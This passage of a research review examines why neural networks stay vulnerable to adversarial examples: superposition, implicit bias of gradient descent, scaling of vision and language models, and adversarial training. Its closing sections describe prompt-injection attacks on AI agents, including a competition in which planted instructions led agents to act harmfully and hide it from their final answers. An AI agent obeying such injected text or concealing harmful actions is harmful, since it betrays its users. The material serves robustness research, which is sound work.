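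Ordinary regularisation does not reliably help either. Weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting, shrinks the weights at every update. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, strong weight decay reduced superposition because the network stopped representing the rarer features. In the vision transformers of Stevinson and colleagues, it had the opposite effect. As weight decay increased, the number of effective dimensions used to represent the ten classes fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between interference and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The results probably differ because a classifier cannot drop any of its classes, so compression forces them to overlap. Using weight decay to reduce overfitting could therefore make interference worse.

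Changing the architecture might do more. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that superposition would be less useful in networks that run only some of their neurons on each input, because extra neurons then add little computation. It predicts less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which work this way. The survey found no direct test of that prediction.

Adversarial examples may persist even if they are a defect in the model. Gorton and Lewis attribute this defect to the way networks store features. But they also write that, if superposition is the primary cause, the trade-off is "fundamental and unavoidable", because a robust network would have to give up the capacity that superposition provides. On that view, a network of any size could remain vulnerable as long as storing more features in superposition lowers its loss.

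## Whether an accurate and robust classifier exists, and whether training finds it

The pessimistic forecast could hold even if accurate, robust classifiers exist, because standard training might still lead to classifiers that are not robust. If a network had to give up accuracy to become robust, no improvement in training could achieve both.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

The best-known argument for an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness is the bound that Tsipras and colleagues proved for their artificial task. That bound loosens as the one robust feature becomes more reliable. If the feature matches the label 99.9% of the time (p = 0.999), the bound limits robust accuracy only for classifiers with a standard error rate below 0.1%, which are more accurate than the robust feature alone.

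The trade-off therefore depends on the robust features alone not being enough for perfect accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their task assumes this. They add that even when a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, as many people infer from human vision, trained models might still rely on non-robust features.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether accuracy and robustness conflict in real datasets by measuring how far apart the classes lie. If any two pictures with different labels are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every picture correctly and keeps its answer under any change smaller than r, because the regions within r of each class do not overlap. The distances below use the l-infinity norm.

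| Dataset | Attack budget | Smallest distance between training pictures with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| ImageNet, nine classes | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Half the CIFAR-10 distance is 0.106, more than three times the budget. For the house numbers, half the distance is 0.047, which is still above the budget. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from the training methods and is not inherent in these datasets.

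Their result shows that a robust classifier exists for the pictures in the dataset, but not that anyone could learn it from the training set. The obvious way to try is to give each picture the label of the nearest training picture, but this gets well under half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures right. The measured distances may also overstate how far apart the classes are, since a dataset contains only a tiny sample of the possible pictures. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% as adversarial training is scaled up, partly because some of the altered pictures fool people too. For those pictures, a change within the budget makes the class unclear, even though the nearest picture in the dataset with another label is much further away.

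In some tasks, the most accurate classifier is also close to the most robust. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, studied data that form K clusters, some labelled +1 and the rest −1. The cluster centres have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so any two are √2 apart. No classifier can reliably withstand an l2 change of half that distance, about 0.71. The most accurate classifier possible gives each point the label of its nearest centre, or very nearly does, and it withstands changes almost that large when the clusters are tight.

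### What robustness costs in data and computation

A robust classifier may exist but take more data to learn than one that is only accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for two overlapping Gaussian clouds in d dimensions in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. With a suitable amount of noise, a single labelled example is enough for 99% standard accuracy. For a fixed l-infinity budget, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as √d, whatever the learning algorithm. A developer who collects only enough data for good standard accuracy could end up with a fragile model even if the training method had no bias towards fragile features.

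This makes a shortage of data one possible cause of vulnerability that developers can fix. But a shortage does not explain why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the MNIST training set and found that adversarial training raised standard accuracy when examples were scarce. As they added examples, the advantage shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks were less accurate than the standard ones.

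The accuracy gap between standard and robust networks has since narrowed. In 2019, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues was more than four points less accurate than their standard one. The RobustBench leader of April 2026 is less than two points below that same standard network, despite training against a harder perturbation budget. But the leader also had far more training data, and a standard network with the same resources would probably do better. The leader loses 20 points of accuracy under attack, a much larger gap than the one between it and the standard network.

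Several groups have asked how far more computation would close that gap. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) fitted the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack to a power law:

accuracy = C × (arithmetic operations in training)^α

If α were 0.05, for example, ten times the computation would multiply accuracy by 10^0.05, or about 1.12. The fitted growth was slow, much slower than others had found for standard training. Synthetic training images improved it considerably.

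In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues used 238 training runs and more than 10²² operations to fit laws that also account for the quality of the synthetic images. The laws showed that the previous record holder's network was too large for its computing budget, and a better-balanced run matched it with 20% less computation. The same laws predict a plateau near 90%.

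*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found a similar slowdown for certified robust accuracy, which counts only pictures whose label provably cannot change within the budget. The networks were 1-Lipschitz, meaning their output can never change by more than their input does. Each doubling of the data helped less than the one before, and the gains eventually stopped unless the network was also made larger. The lower quality of the generated pictures may be part of the reason.

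Standard and robust accuracy have risen together in these runs, which is hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off at today's accuracy levels. But all of the runs trained for robustness, so they don't show whether standard training would find the same solution.

### A robust boundary that standard training misses

Ilyas and colleagues give a small example in which an accurate and robust classifier exists but standard training would not find it. Each data point has two coordinates, both of which predict the label, and many boundaries separate the classes perfectly. One of these boundaries ignores the second coordinate and is also perfectly robust. They write that any standard loss would lead to an accurate but non-robust boundary, and that only robust training makes the classifier ignore the second coordinate.

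A version with more coordinates shows how this can happen. Suppose the first number in each input equals the label y, and each of 100 others equals 0.1y, so every number predicts the label perfectly. If a linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and trains by gradient descent on cross-entropy, each step adds a multiple of (1, 0.1, …, 0.1) to the weights, so they stay in those proportions. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the score in favour of the correct label is 1 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2. An l-infinity attack that can change each number by up to 0.2 lowers the score by 0.2 × (1 + 100 × 0.1) = 2.2, to −0.2, and the classifier gets every input wrong. Under the same attack, a classifier that used only the first number, with a weight of 1, would still have a score of 0.8.

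In this example, the training algorithm determines which classifier is learned. The loss doesn't rule out the robust classifier, since either classifier can bring cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero by scaling up its weights. Suppose the training program instead changed one weight at a time, always the one with the largest gradient. It would change only the first weight, whose gradient is ten times larger than any other, so standard training would produce the robust classifier. The phrase "any standard loss" therefore omits a condition on the training algorithm.

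In other tasks, the loss differs between robust and fragile classifiers. In the Tsipras task with p = 0.999, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 99.9% accurate with or without an attack. Its average loss under the support vector machine's loss function is 0.002, because its loss is 2 on one input in a thousand. A classifier that gives equal weight to the strong feature and the pooled weak ones has an average loss of about 0.00005, but an attacker can make it fail about 99.9% of the time. Theorem 2.2 covers only values of p up to 0.975, but the fragile classifier clearly still has the lower loss here. Minimising the standard loss therefore leads away from the accurate and robust classifier.

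### How gradient descent chooses among perfect classifiers

A large network can usually fit its training set in many ways, and the training algorithm's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others is its implicit bias. Most theory of implicit bias uses two-layer ReLU networks. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The second layer takes a weighted sum of these outputs.

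Earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky established what such networks tend towards under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network fits every training example, its weights keep growing, and their proportions approach a solution of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ · N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

N(x) is the network's score and θ contains all its weights. The problem is to find the smallest weights that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The theorem guarantees only that training reaches a stationary point of this problem, where no small adjustment gives an immediate improvement. That point may not be the best solution overall. For a linear classifier, small weights mean a large l2 distance between the examples and the boundary, so one would expect a bias toward small weights to improve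 robustness.

Training a two-layer network can produce a non-robust classifier even when a robust one exists, as Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022). They assumed that the training inputs have length √d, where d is the input dimension, that they are nearly perpendicular to one another, and that each label has a fair share of the examples. The number of examples m must also be small, at most about d/3 even when the inputs are exactly perpendicular. Under these assumptions, there is a robust network whose answer changes only under a perturbation of length proportional to √d. Yet in every network that gradient flow can converge to, a perturbation of length on the order of √(d/m) changes the answer on every training example.

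*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to test examples and larger training sets. Its data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, and the training set needs only about k ln²(d) examples. The paper proved that gradient flow gives a network that does well on new data, however many neurons it has, so the implicit bias of gradient flow prevents harmful overfitting. The same bias makes the network vulnerable to perturbations of order √(d/k), and more training data of the same kind would not help, although a network exists that withstands perturbations of size √d/8.

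### A worked example with 16 clusters

A dataset with 16 clusters is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose each cluster is a kind of picture, with eight kinds labeled +1 and eight labeled −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, we represent each picture by 16 numbers, one for each kind, and leave out the noise. A picture of the first kind has a 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else.

A network with two neurons can classify these pictures perfectly. The positive neuron adds the eight numbers for the +1 kinds, and the negative neuron adds the other eight. The score is the positive neuron's output minus the negative neuron's. For a picture of the first kind, the score is 1 − 0 = 1.

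An attacker subtracts 0.075 from each of the first eight numbers and adds 0.075 to each of the others. The l2 length of this change is √(16 × 0.075²) = 0.3. The first sum falls from 1 to 0.4, the second rises from 0 to 0.6, and the score becomes −0.2. Each number changes only slightly, but each neuron adds up eight of these changes. The same perturbation works on all eight +1 kinds, and its reverse works on the −1 kinds. It would also fool any other network that learned the same two sums, so attacks transfer.

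A more robust network has one neuron for each kind. Each neuron takes a single number, subtracts ½, and doubles any positive remainder. After the same attack, the first neuron outputs 2 × (0.925 − 0.5) = 0.85 and all the others output zero, because 0.075 is far below their threshold. The attacker now has to make the picture resemble one particular kind from the other class, which takes a change of about 0.71.

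Training tends towards small weights, so it will tend to find the design that needs the smallest sum of squared weights to give every picture a score of 1.

| Network | Total of squared weights | Score after the attack | Shortest change that gives the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons, each adding up eight kinds | 11.3 | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| One neuron per kind, no threshold | 32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
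| One neuron per kind, threshold of ½ | 71.6 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The most fragile network uses by far the least weight, because sharing a neuron among eight kinds saves weight and thresholds require more. The shortest successful attack on the shared design has length 1/√K, where K is the total number of kinds, so the design becomes more fragile as the classes become more varied.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that gradient descent reaches the shared design in a limited number of steps. They assumed perpendicular clusters, very small starting weights and a fixed second layer. Each neuron's weights come to point along the average of the cluster centres for one label. The resulting network is nearly perfect on clean data but almost always wrong under attacks of order √(d/k).

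In this setting, each cluster centre is a robust feature, and the network creates a non-robust feature by averaging the centres. The data contain everything a robust classifier needs, so the fragility comes from how the network combines the features, whereas the feature account attributes it to non-robust features already in the data. This supports the forecast that standard training will not bring robustness, but for a different reason, which a change in the network or the labels might remove.

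### Changing the direction of the bias

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proposed a modified ReLU neuron. It raises the ReLU output to a power p, then divides the result by the length of the neuron's weight vector raised to the power p − 1. When p = 1, it is an ordinary ReLU.

The same bookkeeping shows why this could work. If one neuron covers n perpendicular clusters, the smallest total of squared weights per cluster is

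2 × n^((p − 2)/2)

With p = 1 this is 2/√n, so sharing saves weight. With p = 2 it is always 2, and sharing makes no difference. With p = 3 it is 2√n, so a separate neuron for each cluster uses the least weight. In the example with 16 kinds, the shared design would now need a weight of 90.5 and the separate one 32. Cubing also acts as a threshold, because 0.075³ is only about 0.0004. After the attack the separate design has a score of 0.79.

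Early training also favours averages of clusters with an ordinary ReLU and single clusters with p = 3. Suppose a neuron's weights have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with one cluster centre and 0.3 with another of the same label. With an ordinary ReLU, both clusters pull on the neuron equally, so the ratio of the two similarities shrinks and the weights drift towards the average of the two centres. With p = 3, each cluster's pull is proportional to the square of its similarity, so the first pulls four times as hard as the second and the ratio grows.

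In 2024 Min and Vidal had only partial proofs and left the outcome of training as a conjecture. In 2025 they proved the conjecture for p above 2, showing that when the clusters are tight, gradient flow with small starting weights converges to a classifier nearly as robust as any classifier can be. The training set contains no adversarial examples and the loss is ordinary squared error, so robustness provably emerges from standard training in this case.

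The choice of neuron mattered a lot in their simulation, which had 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions. An ordinary two-layer ReLU network did not become robust, and neither did a four-layer network, a network with tanh activations, or a linear classifier.

The evidence from real images is more limited. Min and Vidal trained small networks to tell even from odd MNIST digits, and those with a higher power p were more robust and slightly more accurate. The neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement. The result also needs testing with attacks that do not use gradients, because high powers shrink the gradient, as the 2024 paper notes when it warns against making p too large.

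More detailed labels can also reverse the implicit bias, so that it favours robustness. Li, Pan and colleagues proved that if the training labels name the cluster and not just the class, gradient descent learns each cluster's centre separately. Adding up the cluster probabilities within each class then gives a classifier whose robustness is optimal up to a constant factor. The paper also constructs a fragile network that fits the detailed labels almost perfectly, so the labels alone do not guarantee robustness, but gradient descent avoids that network.

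They tested the idea on 18-layer networks by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. Networks trained on all ten labels withstood PGD better than networks trained on the two group labels. Likewise, networks trained on all ten digit labels were more robust than networks trained only to tell odd digits from even ones. Sanyal and colleagues had seen a similar benefit from training on the fine classes of CIFAR-100. But ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train on ten labels, and their robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.5 is still about zero, so ten labels evidently do not separate everything that a network might average.

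### Which assumptions carry over to large networks

The finding that vulnerability does not depend on width carries over best. Vardi and colleagues found that networks with 100 neurons and networks with 8,000 were almost equally vulnerable, and Frei and colleagues' theorem holds for any width. Adding neurons does not change which solution has the smallest weights.

The conditions on the data are much harder to meet. Frei and colleagues limit the number of clusters according to the dimension and the noise. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 numbers, the limit is nine perpendicular clusters if the noise is very small, and zero at the highest noise level the theorem permits. Li, Pan and colleagues need a dimension of the order of k¹⁰ for k clusters, which could mean ten billion dimensions for ten clusters. These conditions are probably stricter than the effect requires.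 Li, Pan and colleagues saw the predicted averaging in a simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, and Vardi and colleagues found the predicted perturbation in training sets far larger than their theorem covers.

Photographs do not form perpendicular clusters in pixel space, but their features inside a trained network come closer to doing so. Min and Vidal saw clusters in the features of a 152-layer ImageNet network, and Li, Pan and colleagues found averaging when they retrained the last two layers of a CIFAR-10 network. The theorems may therefore describe the final layers fairly well. But an attacker changes pixels, and the theorems do not cover how the earlier layers transform that change.

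The size of the attack is a further difficulty for the averaging explanation. In the clustered tasks, a successful perturbation is about 1/√K times the length of the input. With ten clusters that is 32%, which is large enough to notice. The usual l2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, only 1.8% of the length of an image whose values are all about one half (about 28). For averaging alone to explain failures at this budget, the network would have to average about 3,000 perpendicular clusters, almost as many as the input space can hold. Averaging can therefore explain only part of the failures of image classifiers, unless the earlier layers greatly magnify the attacker's change.

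The results of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues also describe training that continues until the loss is practically zero. In Vardi and colleagues' experiments, it fell below 10⁻³⁰. A small image classifier can fit its training set almost perfectly, but a large language model cannot bring its loss near zero, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The theorem on feature averaging does not require near-zero loss, because it follows training step by step, but it assumes very small starting weights and only two labels. A language model learns to predict one of many thousands of tokens, which is much more detailed supervision than two labels. According to the theorem on detailed labels, this should reduce averaging, but that theorem assumes that every cluster has its own label.

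## The view that robustness comes with capability, and what scaling shows

The theorems about implicit bias apply to small networks and simple data, whereas the capability view is a forecast that general progress alone will make large models robust.

### The case for expecting robustness

An image of a dog with a faint cat pattern added still shows the dog's outline, ears and legs, so a network that labels it "cat" with near certainty gives the pattern too much weight. A more capable model would detect the conflict between the fine detail and the overall shape, and would rely on the shape or at least become less confident. If this is right, adversarial examples result from limited capability, as does failing to recognise a dog in an unusual pose, and general progress should remove both kinds of error.

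Systems that learn well from the same world should represent it in similar ways. A child sees far more than the 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet's usual training set, so early networks may have made strange errors only because they had too little data and too few neurons. With more of both, a network's errors should come to resemble a person's.

The history of the field gives this hope some support. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Gleave (2024) pointed out that some problems were solved with more computing power and data after more than a decade of research had failed to solve them. Gleave thought it far from obvious whether the same would happen with robustness.

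Scale makes adversarial training, or training against attacks, more effective in image networks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which adversarially trained image networks became more robust when they were larger or had more data for pre-training, the general training that comes before training on a specific task. The scaling laws for adversarially trained image networks show the same effect. These results don't establish the capability view, which requires scale to improve robustness without adversarial training.

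The feature account predicts that robustness won't come with capability, so comparing models of different sizes that have had no adversarial training is a fair test of the two views.

### Do larger models see more like people?

Many image networks rely on texture more than people do. The usual test has 1,200 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that follow the shape, counting only answers that name one of the two objects, and people score 0.96.

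*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) described an image network more than five times the size of any earlier one of its type. It scored 0.87, closer to people than any model before it. *VFA* (2024) measured how wide a range of detail networks use to recognise objects. People use a band about one octave wide, in which the finest detail is twice as fine as the coarsest. Networks use a wider band, but it narrows as they grow, and the paper's trend line reaches the human width at about 31 billion parameters.

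These findings support the capability view only weakly, because shape bias is easy to change without improving the network. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested a large version of OpenCLIP, a family of networks trained to match web pictures with their captions. Although it was trained on about two billion pictures, its shape bias was only 0.60. Blurring the test pictures steadily raised the score without any change to the network.

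The same paper offers an explanation for the high shape bias of Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had earlier used as a classifier. Those researchers measured a shape bias of 0.99 and suggested that learning to generate pictures had made Imagen more human-like. But Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. Wolff and colleagues found that shrinking the input could account for the higher shape bias in ordinary networks too.

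*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports no clear preference for shape across OpenCLIP models, and attributes this to flaws in the test rather than to the models. On the paper's own measure, models that were more sensitive to both shape and texture were more accurate. This is closer to what the feature account would predict, since a better model would use every cue that helps. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that large models that take both pictures and text remain well below people at recognising abstract shapes. The models did much better when the shape belonged to a familiar kind of object, while people were nearly perfect either way.

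A model could match the human score, following the shape in 96% of these pictures, and still be vulnerable to attack. The test measures which of two visible cues a model follows, whereas an attacker makes changes too small to see. Such a change could disrupt how the model computes the shape.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Average-case robustness is accuracy on images with noise, bad weather or other changes not chosen to fool the model. Worst-case robustness, measured as robust accuracy, is accuracy when an attacker searches for the most damaging change. Claims that larger models are more robust often concern the average case.

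The average case does improve with scale. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested 36 image models on six groups of changes, including random shifts in colour, semi-transparent geometric masks, noise and weather effects, and artistic versions of the objects. The paper calls these changes attacks, but they do not follow the gradient of the model under test. The failure rate, averaged over the six groups, fitted the line

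failure rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(number of parameters)

The line gives a failure rate of about 34% for a model with 100 million parameters (adjustable weights) and 21% for one with a billion. Models with ten times more training data had a failure rate 3.2 points lower, but larger models are usually trained on more data. When the researchers separated the two effects, the data accounted for only 0.5 points.

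Average-case progress can carry over to the worst case, but slowly. Suppose that a picture lies at distance r from a flat decision boundary, and that random noise with standard deviation σ is added to each of its numbers. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, so the chance of an error is

Φ( −r / σ )

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. For a CIFAR-10 picture with σ = 0.1, an error rate of 1% means the boundary is 0.23 away. Cutting the error rate tenfold, to 0.1%, moves the boundary only to 0.31. To withstand the usual l2 budget of 0.5, the classifier could make only about one error in 3.5 million noisy pictures. The noise has a typical length of 5.5, eleven times the attacker's budget.

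The two kinds of robustness can also conflict. A published comment on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues reported that adversarial training cut accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. Fog changes a picture gradually over large areas. Standard networks cope well with such coarse changes but badly with finer ones, and adversarial training makes them better at handling fine changes but worse at handling coarse ones. This also explains why adversarial training can help with other kinds of damage, as it did with blurred and noisy medical images.

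A similar conflict appears in CLIP, the OpenAI model on which OpenCLIP is based. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions of CLIP, including one that another group had trained further on adversarial examples from ImageNet. The extra training barely changed its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, which went from 75.5% to 74.9%. But on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because earlier classifiers got them wrong, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 19.8%. Wang and colleagues suspect that this short extra training overfits to ImageNet, so some of the loss may come from the narrow dataset rather than from robustness.

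Measuring only average-case robustness could therefore lead to the conclusion that adversarial training makes a model less robust, while measuring only the worst case would lead to the opposite conclusion, so neither test can replace the other.

### Large vision models under attack

When researchers attack large vision models directly, the improvement with scale almost disappears. DINOv2 is a family of networks that Meta trained on 142 million selected images without labels. Its two largest networks had the lowest average-case failure rates in the comparison of 36 models. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) used 50 steps of PGD to attack three smaller DINOv2 networks, including the second-largest. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

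| Model | Task | Budget | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, 21 million parameters | Classification | 3/255 | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2, 21 million | Finding matching pictures | 3/255 | 84.5% | 0.5% |
| DINOv2, 86 million | Finding matching pictures | 3/255 | 88.2% | 0.5% |
| DINOv2, 300 million | Finding matching pictures | 3/255 | 88.9% | 0.5% |
| OpenAI CLIP | ImageNet classification | 4/255 | 76.6% | 0% |
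| CLIP, adversarially pre-trained | ImageNet classification | 4/255 | 74.8% | 60.0% |

Image retrieval is scored by mean average precision, which is high when the correct images rank at the top. A fourteenfold increase in size improved performance on unaltered images but made no difference under PGD attacks. Every perturbation budget was at most half the usual one for CIFAR-10.

The last two rows show what training against attacks adds. Wang and colleagues trained a CLIP model from scratch on adversarially altered pictures. It was almost as accurate as OpenAI's version on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and it kept most of that accuracy under attack. The comparison isn't exact, because their network was larger and learned from different data, but neither difference is likely to explain a 60-point gap when scale did so little for DINOv2.

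Belousov and colleagues also dithered the altered pictures, reducing each colour to three levels and spreading the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. Under their strongest attack, dithering raised the matching score to 72.0% for the smallest network, 82.8% for the middle one and 88.9% for the largest. This result favours larger networks, which may recognise coarsened pictures better once the coarsening has broken up the attack.

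In that comparison, the attacker did not know about the dithering. When the researchers also tested attackers who did know, the best version of the defence lost little accuracy. But dithering has no usable gradient, so these attackers had to approximate one, and defences of this kind have often failed against a better approximation.

The evidence so far suggests that a model that can reason about a picture in words still won't notice that something is wrong. PaliGemma, a three-billion-parameter model, answers questions about pictures by passing the output of an image network to a language model, which cannot recover information that the image network fails to pass on. Belousov and colleagues attacked only the image network, without using the questions. Accuracy dropped from 77.1% to 32.7% on open-ended questions and from 95.9% to 71.0% on yes-or-no questions.

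Some models lose less accuracy under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), LLaVA, another model of this type, lost up to 36 points, while Llama 3.2 Vision lost only about 10. The paper suggests that Llama's architecture and larger pre-training dataset may explain the difference, and notes that robustness did not simply follow benchmark scores. But Llama's accuracy stopped falling as the attacker's budget grew, even though a larger budget gives an attacker more options. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a sign of obfuscated gradients, so the attack may have been too weak. Zhang and colleagues also misled much larger commercial systems with pictures made for other models, which suggests that scale has not solved the problem.

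### Language models of different sizes

Howe and colleagues ran the most systematic test of how scale affects adversarial robustness in language models. Some earlier studies had found larger models harder to attack, but at least one type of attack, which uses very long prompts, often worked better on them.

The study used two families of openly available models. Pythia has ten models, all trained on the same text in the same way, which makes it well suited to isolating the effect of size. The versions in the study ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models are more capable, and the study used sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues replaced each model's output layer with one that chooses between two labels, then trained it on 20,000 ordinary examples of a task. There were six such tasks:

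- deciding whether an email is spam;
- deciding whether a film review is positive;
- judging whether a reply is helpful, using a dataset of people's preferences;
- judging whether a reply is harmless, using the same kind of data;
- checking whether two passwords match;
- checking which of two words is longer.

The attacker could only add a short string of tokens to the text. This doesn't change the correct label, since a spam email with ten odd tokens at the end is still spam. One attack tried random tokens, another used the model's gradient to choose better ones, and a third built up the string by searching through likely continuations. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model had been right before it. Otherwise, when comparing model sizes, a small model's ordinary errors would look like a lack of robustness.

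Larger Pythia models were often more robust, but not reliably. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. On word length, size made no apparent difference. For Qwen2.5, size seemed to help on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and not clearly on helpfulness.

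In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier account of the project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) compared models that differed only in their random seeds or in which late stage of pre-training they started from. These chance differences sometimes affected robustness more than a tenfold change in size did. The researchers suggest that training can reach many solutions that work equally well on ordinary text, that only some of these are robust, and that size has little influence on which one it reaches.

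This explanation fits the theory of implicit bias, in which the standard loss doesn't distinguish robust solutions from fragile ones. Under this explanation, training could also produce a robust solution by chance. If so, a developer could train several models and keep the most robust one, but would have to attack them all to identify it.

A defender of the capability view could object that these tasks are too easy to test the effect of capability. Even the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of unaltered spam examples correctly, so the larger ones had little room to improve. The models are also small by current standards. Both points limit how far the results extend to the strongest models. But the capability view predicts that general competence brings robustness, and a model with billions of parameters is far more competent with language than one with 7.6 million. Gleave noted that on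 spam the attack success rate fell from around 90% to 10% only over a thousandfold increase in model size, which is an inefficient way to gain robustness.

On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently harder to attack. For this test, Howe and colleagues used versions that had already gone through safety training. They think this training explains the trend, because larger models learn more from each example of an attack.

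### Whether attack or defence gains more from computing power

To test that explanation, Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size.

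Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, so they were more sample-efficient. But each round takes more computing power for a larger model, and larger models needed more in total. Scale is therefore most useful when attacked examples are hard to get, such as when people have to write them by hand.

Larger models also generalized better to new attacks, within limits. All the training attacks put their tokens at the end of the text. When the attacker instead inserted them 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while many smaller ones did not. No model reliably resisted tokens placed at the beginning. The 2024 account suggests that large models may learn a rule such as ignoring the last few tokens if they look suspicious, which would explain why their protection did not extend to the beginning of the text.

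Attackers benefit from computing power too. Their success rate rose smoothly as they spent more, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models. The study measured how much the attacker must spend to succeed 2% of the time after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. If the relationship is a power law,

attacker's cost = constant × (defender's cost)^s

then s decides who gains when both sides spend more. With s = 1, doubling the defence budget would double the cost of a successful attack. Howe and colleagues found s below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling the defence budget would raise the attacker's cost by only 41%. Gleave also noted that defence took far more computing power than attack in absolute terms.

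At any fixed model size, attackers gain more than defenders from added computing power. But larger adversarially trained models were harder to attack when the same computing power was spent on defence, and if that trend continues, defence could eventually have the advantage. This is the study's most hopeful result, but it is a forecast about models that developers train against attacks, and it is based on a few tasks and one main method of defence. Gleave added that attackers have more to gain from breaking a more capable model, so they may be willing to spend more.

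### Longer reasoning at run time

Many recent language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This is another way capability might lead to robustness, since a model that misreads a text at first might correct itself as it reasons. Howe and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zaremba and others suggesting that more computation at run time can reliably improve robustness.

A public competition provides a small test of this idea. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected attacks on 13 models, then tried 2,449 of the successful ones on two versions of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The attacks worked 35% of the time on the version without extended reasoning and 30% of the time on the version with it. The benefit of reasoning may be larger than this, because some of the attacks were written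 for the reasoning version and none for the other. But the two versions may differ in their training as well as in how long they reason.

Extended reasoning isn't enough to make a model robust. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of only three models in the competition that used it, and it was the most vulnerable of the 13. Text that an attacker controls becomes part of what the model reasons about, so it can influence every later step. Gleave suggested that attacks resembling social engineering might become more effective as models grow more capable, because the models pick up on more misleading patterns in their data.

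Long reasoning also makes robustness harder to measure. Each attempt takes the attacker more computation, and a gradient is harder to follow through hundreds of generated words. If an attack fails, the model may have resisted it, or the search may have been too short. Evaluations of image networks that run many rounds of computation have had the same problem.

### Attack success rates for frontier models

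Evidence on the most capable models comes mainly from prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in the emails, web pages or files that an AI agent reads while it works. This differs from an adversarial example in the strict sense, since the added text may be long and readable. To resist the attack, the model must tell which instructions it should follow, and a capable model might be expected to do this well.

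Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff from leading AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes, ran the competition with 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts. Of these, 8,648 succeeded. An attack generally counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and left no sign of it in its final answer. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

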